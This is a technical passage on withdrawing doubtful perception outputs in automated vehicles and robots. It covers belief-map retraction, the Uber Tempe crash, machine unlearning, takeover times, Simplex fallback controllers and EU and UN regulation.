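Heckman and colleagues combine several of these safeguards in a map that stores claims such as "this element is a car". The claims come from a vision-language model, and a more predictable geometric channel checks them where it can. The map's two counts for each belief, α for the claim and β against it, both start at 1, and the probability of the claim is α/(α + β). When the model makes a claim about one element, the system updates the counts:

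$$\alpha'=\alpha+w\,\frac{\Lambda}{1+\Lambda},\qquad \beta'=\beta+w\,\frac{1}{1+\Lambda}$$

Here Λ is the likelihood ratio for the model's reported confidence. The system learns this ratio by isotonic regression from earlier claims that the geometric channel could check. The weight *w* is at most 1 and is lower when few such checks exist. If Λ is 5 and *w* is 1, a first claim adds 0.83 to α and 0.17 to β, which raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.61.

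If the geometric channel contradicts a new claim, the system refuses the claim and puts the disagreement in a queue. If agreement follows within 10 steps, the system marks the disagreement as resolved but still doesn't add the claim, because adding it would erase the record of the conflict.

A quarantine is meant to catch claims that pass this check but would change a belief sharply. The system holds any claim that would change the belief by more than 0.5 nats, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and waits up to 10 steps for more evidence. It adds the claim to the map if the evidence supports it, discards the claim if the evidence contradicts it, and adds it at a quarter of its weight if neither kind arrives.

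With the published settings, the quarantine should rarely activate. One claim adds at most 1 to the counts, which changes a belief with counts of 1 and 1 by at most 0.31 nats. The change can exceed the limit of 0.5 nats only if the belief has almost no support for the new claim and at least about six counts against it. An update can therefore flip the belief without being quarantined, although Heckman and colleagues write that the quarantine intercepts every such update. For example, with counts of 1.4 and 1.6, the claim in the earlier example would raise the probability from 0.47 to 0.56, and the change would be well below the limit.

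Adding refusal to a version that only calibrated claims produced the gain in car precision described earlier, from 43.9% to 99.7%. On the same street scenes, it also raised the mean *overlap score* from 0.180 to 0.522. This score is the number of correctly labelled elements divided by the number that either have the label or should have it. When an ordinary trained segmenter replaced human annotation as the geometric channel, the mean score was 0.442, still nearly twice the 0.235 of the best method outside the framework.

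| Overlap score on street scenes | Calibration only | With refusal, human annotation | With refusal, trained segmenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.331 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Pedestrians | 0.120 | 0.211 | 0.180 |
| Traffic signs | 0.089 | 0.560 | 0.362 |
| Mean | 0.180 | 0.522 | 0.442 |

The result for pedestrians was worse than the mean suggests. Even when human annotation was used as the check, only 21% of the elements the map labelled as pedestrians were pedestrians, although it found 98% of the real ones. Indoors, the mean score rose from 0.345 to 0.884, but the test filtered out most false labels in advance, so that score measures little more than recall.

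In one 60-second drive, the system refused 1,255 claims that the calibration-only version would have added to the map. In a test on 982 pairs of observations, switching to a different vision-language model changed the full system's Brier score by only 0.001, while the uncalibrated methods' scores worsened by 0.06 to 0.11.

### Whether the retraction is exact

None of these results tests the retraction operator, which recomputes the two counts from the log without the withdrawn claim. Heckman and colleagues say the recomputation is exact for claims that didn't go through the quarantine.

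The retraction operator gives the correct sum of the remaining entries. That sum may differ from the belief the map would contain if the withdrawn claim had never arrived, because the claim may have affected the size of later entries. When the geometric channel checks a claim, the result is added to the calibration data from which the system learns Λ. The check also increases the total number of checks, which can raise the weight *w* of later claims. The operator changes neither the calibration data nor the entries already calculated from them.

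Suppose the calibration data contain 50 checked claims with a confidence of about 0.9, and 40 were marked correct. If half of all claims in the much larger full set are true, Λ is 4, and each new claim of this kind adds 0.8 to α and 0.2 to β. After 100 such claims, an element's probability in the map is 0.79. Later inspection shows that the geometric channel's sensor had been fogged and that 20 of the checks, all marked correct, were worthless. Without them, 20 of 30 claims were correct, so Λ should have been 2 and the probability 0.66. Retracting the 20 claims that were wrongly marked correct would leave this element at 0.79, because its 100 entries would stay in the log at their old sizes.

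Refused claims can have the same effect. They are never added to a belief, so the operator has nothing to subtract, but the geometric channel's result for each one can still enter the calibration data. A faulty segmenter could therefore reduce the weight given to good claims long after an engineer has replaced the segmenter.

A single bad claim among thousands of checks changes later weights very little, so simple subtraction will often be good enough. The error it leaves matters when doubt covers a whole period or source, which is also when a system is most likely to need retraction. To remove the doubted claims' influence completely, the system would have to store the raw claims and checks, correct the calibration data, and replay the claims in order. Even that would fail for entries older than 1,000 steps, which the system has merged. If each step were one frame, merging would begin after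 about eight minutes at the street tests' rate of two frames a second.

### Withdrawing a label without losing a position

A system can also remove too much. Uber's test car made this mistake before the fatal crash in Tempe. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the car labelled the woman crossing the road and where it expected her to go:

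| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
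| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The car kept detecting her and reported no sensor failure, but the software stopped using her earlier positions each time it changed her label. Even when a label lasted long enough for a new history to form, the software predicted her path by combining that history with a goal chosen for the label. Its goal for vehicles and bicycles was to follow their lane, so it still failed to predict that she would cross it.

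When an object's label changes from "bicycle" to "other", the system has reason to withdraw the old label and the goal that depends on it, but not a position that lidar measured directly. If lidar places the object 6 metres to the side of the car's path and, one second later, 4.6 metres, the object will reach the path in about 3.3 more seconds at that speed, whether it is a bicycle, a pedestrian or something unknown. In truth maintenance terms, the position has its own justification and should stay "in".

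An object's estimated position sometimes depends on its label, because a single camera can estimate distance from the typical size of that kind of object. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 85 pixels tall in the image is 20 metres away if they are an adult of 1.7 metres, but only 13 metres away if they are a child of 1.1 metres. If the system withdraws the label "adult", it should recalculate the distance from the stored image height. Likewise, a tracker that uses a different motion model for each class should reprocess the measured positions with a more general model. The provenance record must therefore show which parts of an output depended on the label.

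When Uber changed the software to keep an object's history, it also made the software account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The NTSB reports that in Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 identified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and braked in time to prevent the crash. The new version differed in several ways and labelled her correctly early on, so the result doesn't show how much the preserved history would have helped if the labels had kept changing.

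### When doubtful outputs have become training labels

Developers also often use one perception model's outputs as training labels for another model, as Berke and colleagues did when they retrained a detector on MetaCOG's outputs. If those labels are later questioned, deleting them from the dataset doesn't change a network already trained on them. *Machine unlearning* is the attempt to remove their influence from the trained network.

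Removal can be exact for a simple model. Least-squares regression depends on its training data only through sums, so a program can subtract the terms for a bad label, as the robot did with the foggy reading. A neural network has no such sums to subtract from, and it has the same problem as the nonlinear filter on a much larger scale. Each training step starts from weights shaped by all the earlier steps, so a bad label affects how the network learns from every later example.

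Replay is again the most dependable solution. Developers can retrain from a checkpoint saved before the doubtful labels entered the data. This is practical if they update the model every month and the doubtful labels arrived last month. If the labels were in the original training set, only the starting weights are unaffected, and they have to retrain the whole network.

*Sharding* can reduce the amount of retraining. Developers divide the data into parts, train a separate model on each part, and combine the models' outputs, so they need to retrain only the models whose parts contain doubtful labels. If 200 doubtful labels are scattered at random over 50 parts, about 49 parts will contain at least one, and developers will have to retrain almost every model. They need to retrain only one if all 200 labels came from a single foggy drive and they kept each drive in one part. However, each model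 learns from less data, which may make it less accurate.

Other methods aim for a model that is statistically close to a retrained one. The usual guarantee, called *certified removal*, requires for every set of possible models *S* that

$$P(\text{unlearned}\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(\text{retrained}\in S)+\delta$$

and the same with the two models exchanged. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is negligible, and 10% of retrained models would miss a particular pedestrian. The guarantee then allows at most about 11% of unlearned models to miss that pedestrian.

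As of 2026, retraining a large perception network without the doubtful labels is the only general way to guarantee that their influence is completely removed. Proofs of certified removal are strongest for simple models with well-behaved loss functions. Versions for neural networks typically add random noise during training or fine-tuning, which can reduce accuracy. Faster methods adjust the trained weights to make the network worse at reproducing the doubtful labels, but usually without a proof of removal. Tests can show that such a network no longer repeats those labels on the examples tried, but this doesn't prove that the labels no longer influence it.

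Even exact unlearning removes the influence of only those labels that someone has identified. If a fogged camera produced 1,000 wrong labels and a monitor flagged 600, the other 400 still influence the model. Indirect effects also remain. The first model may have labelled data for a second one, and developers may have used the doubtful labels to choose a detection threshold or fit a calibration curve. Each of these needs its own entry in the provenance record and its own correction.

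Unlearning may also remove more than necessary. Doubt about a label is often no reason to discard the image, just as doubt about "bicycle" was no reason to discard a lidar position. If developers delete every image from a foggy drive, the next model has fewer examples of fog and may perform worse in it. If a person or a better sensor can still identify what was on the road, developers can keep the useful images, correct their labels and retrain.

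## Choosing actions while perception is in doubt

Repairing a stored belief can take less than a second if it only requires correcting a track, but weeks if it requires retraining a network. A moving car has to act in the meantime, and the best action depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do as well as on the stored beliefs.

Suppose braking costs 1, for the delay and discomfort, and hitting an obstacle costs 50. If braking always prevents the collision, it pays whenever the probability of an obstacle is above 1/50, or 0.02. With the probabilities worked out earlier for the obstacle example, the choices are:

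| Camera's output | Camera's state | Probability of an obstacle | Expected cost of carrying on | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Working | 0.84 | 42 | Brake |
| Alarm | Degraded | 0.10 | 5 | Brake |
| Silence | Working | 0.006 | 0.3 | Carry on |
| Silence | Degraded | 0.10 | 5 | Brake |

Doubt about an alarm lowers the probability of an obstacle from 0.84 to 0.10, but the car should brake either way. When there is no alarm, doubt about this all-clear raises the probability from 0.006 to 0.10, so the car must now brake. Withdrawing an all-clear therefore matters more here than withdrawing an alarm, even though it changes the probability much less.

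If there was no alarm, braking is the better choice once the chance that the camera was degraded exceeds about 15%. After an alarm, braking is the better choice no matter how doubtful the camera is, because the probability of an obstacle never falls below 0.10.

This result can reverse when a collision is less serious. If a warehouse robot risks only bumping a cardboard box, a collision might be 5 times as bad as a stop, which puts the threshold for stopping at 0.20. The robot should then stop for an alarm from a working camera but not for one from a degraded camera. When there is no alarm, doubt about the camera doesn't change what the robot should do.

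The right action also depends on how common obstacles are. On a road where 1% of scenes contain one, a fully degraded camera leaves the probability of an obstacle at 1%, so under the rule the car keeps driving. But over 100 such scenes, it would have a 63% chance of meeting at least one obstacle, if the scenes are independent. The car should therefore weigh the drawbacks of stopping against the risk over the whole stretch ahead.

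### Responses and the time they take

A car has more options than braking and carrying on. These are rough times for a car travelling at 25 metres a second (90 km/h) and braking at 4 metres per second squared:

| Response | When it fits | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for more data | The car could still stop afterwards | 0.3 s for ten frames |
| Use another sensor | That sensor doesn't share the fault | 0.1 s at ten readings a second |
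| Slow down | The camera still works at short range | 2.9 s to reach 49 km/h |
| Restrict the task | The doubt covers one direction or one kind of object | Almost none, if the affected manoeuvre hasn't begun |
| Hand over to a person | Someone is available and there is time to respond | About 9 s |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Its inputs are still reliable | 0.1 s to switch, then 6.3 s to stop |

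At this speed, the car needs 78 metres to stop. If the possible obstacle is 120 metres away, it can gather evidence for 42 metres, or 1.7 seconds, before it must brake. Waiting is most useful when the cause of the doubt will soon pass, such as a splash or a reflection.

Another sensor can settle faster whether there is an obstacle. Suppose the camera is fully degraded, and a lidar that is right 95% of the time reports a clear path. The probability of an obstacle falls from 0.10 to 0.006, so the car no longer needs to brake. If the lidar reports an obstacle instead, the probability rises to 0.68.

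A car can compensate for a shorter detection range by slowing down. If fog limits reliable detection to 30 metres and the car takes half a second to react, it can stop within that distance only at 49 km/h or less. Slowing to that speed from 90 km/h takes 55 metres and almost three seconds, during which the car is travelling too fast for its detection range. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) suggests that slowing matters most on open roads. In its model, the same rate of perception failure during fast driving harmed safety more between intersections than at them.

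A car can restrict its actions more narrowly than by slowing down. If mud covers only the left camera, the car can keep to its lane and avoid moving left. This is useful only if the system has recorded which decisions depend on that camera.

### Handing over to a person

*Takeover time* usually means the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of it. The average was 2.72 seconds, with means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025).

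Allowing only as much time as the average driver needs to take over would leave many drivers with too little. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, younger drivers who had been reading took an average of 3.61 seconds to begin taking over (standard deviation 1.79 seconds), and older drivers took 4.33 seconds (standard deviation 1.84 seconds). Many studies allow drivers 7 seconds. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, which has the long tail typical of takeover times, about 5% of the younger drivers and 8% of the older ones would need more than 7 seconds to begin.

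The form of a takeover request affects how quickly drivers respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* associates faster takeovers with sound or vibration alerts, previous practice and not holding a device. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links alerts to a 64.7% reduction in takeover time and head-up displays to a 14.8% reduction.

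Drivers also need time to assess the road and complete a manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues compared suggested time allowances with measured takeover times in ten studies and found an average buffer of 6.0 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A car at 25 metres a second covers 216 metres in the combined 8.65 seconds. If its monitor detects fog only after the car has entered it, the car may not have that much room, which is one reason NHTSA asked Tesla about its detection and alert delays.

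Danger can keep growing after a driver takes control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from driver-assistance systems on real roads and examined 2,031 in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

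Braking takes time to work, so the gap would often have kept shrinking for a moment even without a handover. The figures therefore don't show that handovers caused the extra danger. They may also understate the problem for inattentive drivers, because in 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system disengaged.

### Switching to a simpler controller

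The *Simplex architecture* pairs a high-performance controller that engineers can't fully verify, such as a neural network, with a simpler *baseline* controller that they have proved safe. A decision module switches to the baseline when the high-performance controller's actions could become unsafe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two controllers need not do the same job. For example, the network might drive a car across a city, while the baseline only brings it to a stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system for avoiding ground collisions whose backup is a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

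The decision module must switch to the baseline while the baseline can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls states where this is possible *recoverable*, and describes adding a margin for how much the state could change in one time step. For the car at 25 metres a second, a state is recoverable if at least 78 metres of road ahead are clear. If the module checks every 0.1 seconds and the network could accelerate the car at 3 metres per second squared between checks, the module has to switch when about 82.5 metres of clear road remain.

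That guarantee depends on knowing how much road is clear. If a fogged camera supplies the distance, the module may switch too late, even if the baseline has been proved to brake correctly. The module can instead count only road that a trusted source has reported clear. But if fog suddenly cuts this to 30 metres, the car would have to brake at 10.4 metres per second squared, more than most tyres can manage on a dry road.

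A provenance record can help here. Suppose the record shows that the camera was reliable until two seconds ago, when it reported 120 metres of clear road. The car has since covered 50 metres, so it can stop within the remaining 70 by braking at about 4.5 metres per second squared. Something may have entered the road in those two seconds, but the car is in a much better position than if it had to discard every output from the camera.

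Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the baseline is safe, so a neural network can serve as the baseline. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a related design in which the system can always return to the last safe trajectory it computed. If the system has since withdrawn an all-clear that the trajectory relied on, it needs to check the trajectory again.

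### When stopping is dangerous

Many automated vehicles respond to serious doubt with a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which usually ends in a stop. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) analysed publicly documented incidents involving such stops and concluded that stopping alone does not guarantee safety among human road users.

Fog that obscures a car's camera view also hides the car from drivers behind it. Suppose the car stops in its lane, and a driver following at 25 metres a second can see 60 metres ahead. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, that driver needs 82 metres to stop and would hit the car at about 63 km/h.

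If stopping in the cost example has a 10% chance of causing a crash that also costs 50, the expected cost of stopping rises from 1 to 6, and the car should stop only when the probability of an obstacle is above 0.12. Doubt about the alarm now matters, because the car should stop at a probability of 0.84 but not at 0.10. At 0.10, slowing down may be better than stopping or continuing at full speed.

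*Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that stopping in a motorway lane is not usually considered safe. If a failure leaves a car there, the paper recommends that a remote operator check whether it can still reach the hard shoulder. Moving the car is also risky because the connection could drop or the failing car could swerve into the next lane. Choosing where to stop also requires some working perception. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings can't be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends safely.

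### Leaving and resuming normal operation

In a traditional Simplex system, the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). This suits a lasting problem such as a broken sensor, but not a temporary one such as fog. Phan and colleagues therefore add *reverse switching*, which returns control to the neural network. The decision module in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) can also switch back once the system is safe and stable.

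Using the same threshold to leave and resume normal operation can make a car switch back and forth. Suppose the car leaves normal operation when the estimated chance of degradation rises above 15% and resumes when it falls below 15%. If successive estimates are 14%, 17%, 13%, 16%, 8%, 12% and 4%, the car changes mode four times. With a separate threshold of 5% for resuming, it changes only twice, leaving at 17% and returning at 4%.

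Frequent switching between normal and restricted driving makes a car brake and accelerate unpredictably for the drivers around it. Rapid switching can also make the car's motion unstable, even if each controller would be stable alone. Separate thresholds for imposing and lifting restrictions reduce this switching, but they sometimes keep the car restricted after its camera has recovered. That is usually acceptable when a needless slowdown does far less harm than a collision.

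Designers can also require the estimate to stay low for several seconds. But the fault may affect the monitor too, so it is better to check the camera against a working sensor or an object at a known position. The car can then increase its speed in stages and repeat the check at each stage.

### Actions that can't be undone

When an action is irreversible, it can be worth running a check that wouldn't otherwise be needed. Suppose a robot is about to drill into a wall, and its detector finds no pipe. The probabilities are the same as for the silent camera, and the loss is 50 for hitting a pipe and 1 for skipping the hole. If there is a 10% chance that the detector was degraded, the probability of a pipe is about 0.015, so the expected loss from drilling is about 0.75, which is lower than the loss from skipping the hole.

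Now suppose a test that costs 0.1 can establish whether the detector was working. The robot drills if it was and skips the hole if it wasn't. The expected cost, including the test, falls to about 0.45, so the robot should test first, even though drilling immediately was better than giving up. If the robot could feel the pipe and stop before causing damage, the test might not be worth its cost.

Just before taking an irreversible step, the system should check the perception outputs that the step depends on. An overtaking car can drop back early in the manoeuvre, but later it may be safer to finish than to brake beside a lorry. Similarly, a car that has braked for a false alarm shouldn't accelerate at once if the driver behind has already started to pass.

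### Telling others about a withdrawal

A system that shares its outputs can correct its own map and still leave others acting on the error. If a roadside camera reports to an approaching car that a junction is clear, and the camera's view later turns out to have been blocked, the report needs to be retracted quickly. The sender may have no list of recipients, so designers need to plan the retraction message in advance.

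The message should include the identity of the output, the time the doubt began, and whether the evidence undercuts or rebuts the output, so that no recipient mistakes a withdrawn obstacle report for an all-clear. Recipients that passed on the output or combined it with others also need to pass on the withdrawal. Given the costs used above, withdrawn all-clears should take priority over withdrawn alarms.

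A sender that has lost power or its radio link can't send a correction, so designers can give all-clears an expiry time. If an all-clear lapses after half a second unless it is renewed, a car at 25 metres a second can travel at most 12.5 metres on an outdated one.

People need different information depending on what they can still do. A driver about to change lanes needs a short warning that the car hasn't checked the left lane. A security guard who was told that a warehouse was empty all night needs to know that its camera was blocked from 2:00 to 3:30, so that someone can check what happened then.

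### Rules for automated vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets requirements for driverless vehicles in predefined areas or on fixed routes, and for automated parking. The manufacturer must define the conditions in which the system can operate, and the system must recognise those conditions, including fog, rain, snow and light levels. It must also diagnose its own faults.

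If the vehicle reaches the limit of those conditions, or a failure prevents it from driving, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. It must stop in the safest possible place, aiming to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared unless the failure is severe. It must signal the stop to its occupants and other road users, and must also signal major failures to any operator. For faults that don't significantly compromise performance, the regulation requires only a safe response, which could include slowing down or restricting the task. The provisions on fog and faults set no time limit for detecting them.

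The vehicle may leave its stopped state only after self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. This is stricter than waiting for an alarm to end. While the vehicle is stopped, an operator can ask it to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. At that speed, it takes 30 seconds to cover 50 metres, which is a long time in a motorway lane.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated valet parking in March 2026. If a car only appears to have left its permitted area, for example because of a brief positioning error, it may continue as soon as it confirms that it is still inside. The regulation thus treats a doubt that has been withdrawn differently from a real fault that has ended. It also limits these cars to 30 km/h, which makes a mistaken restart less dangerous than on a fast road.

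On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted rules that Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk, and must monitor and report on them in service. According to a meeting report collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety case and management than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

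The UN rules call the fallback state a *mitigated risk condition*. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says that the rules specify when a vehicle must reach this state but not how. Under this guidance, the vehicle should stop fully with the parking brake on, for example in its lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking space.

That flexibility lets a manufacturer fit the response to the road and the fault, but also makes a bad choice harder to detect. In an April 2026 proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering standards body SAE pointed out that the draft rules required a report when a vehicle failed to reach the fallback state, but not when it reached that state in an unsafe place. Under that wording, a car that lost the use of its cameras in fog and stopped in a motorway lane could count as having completed its fallback.
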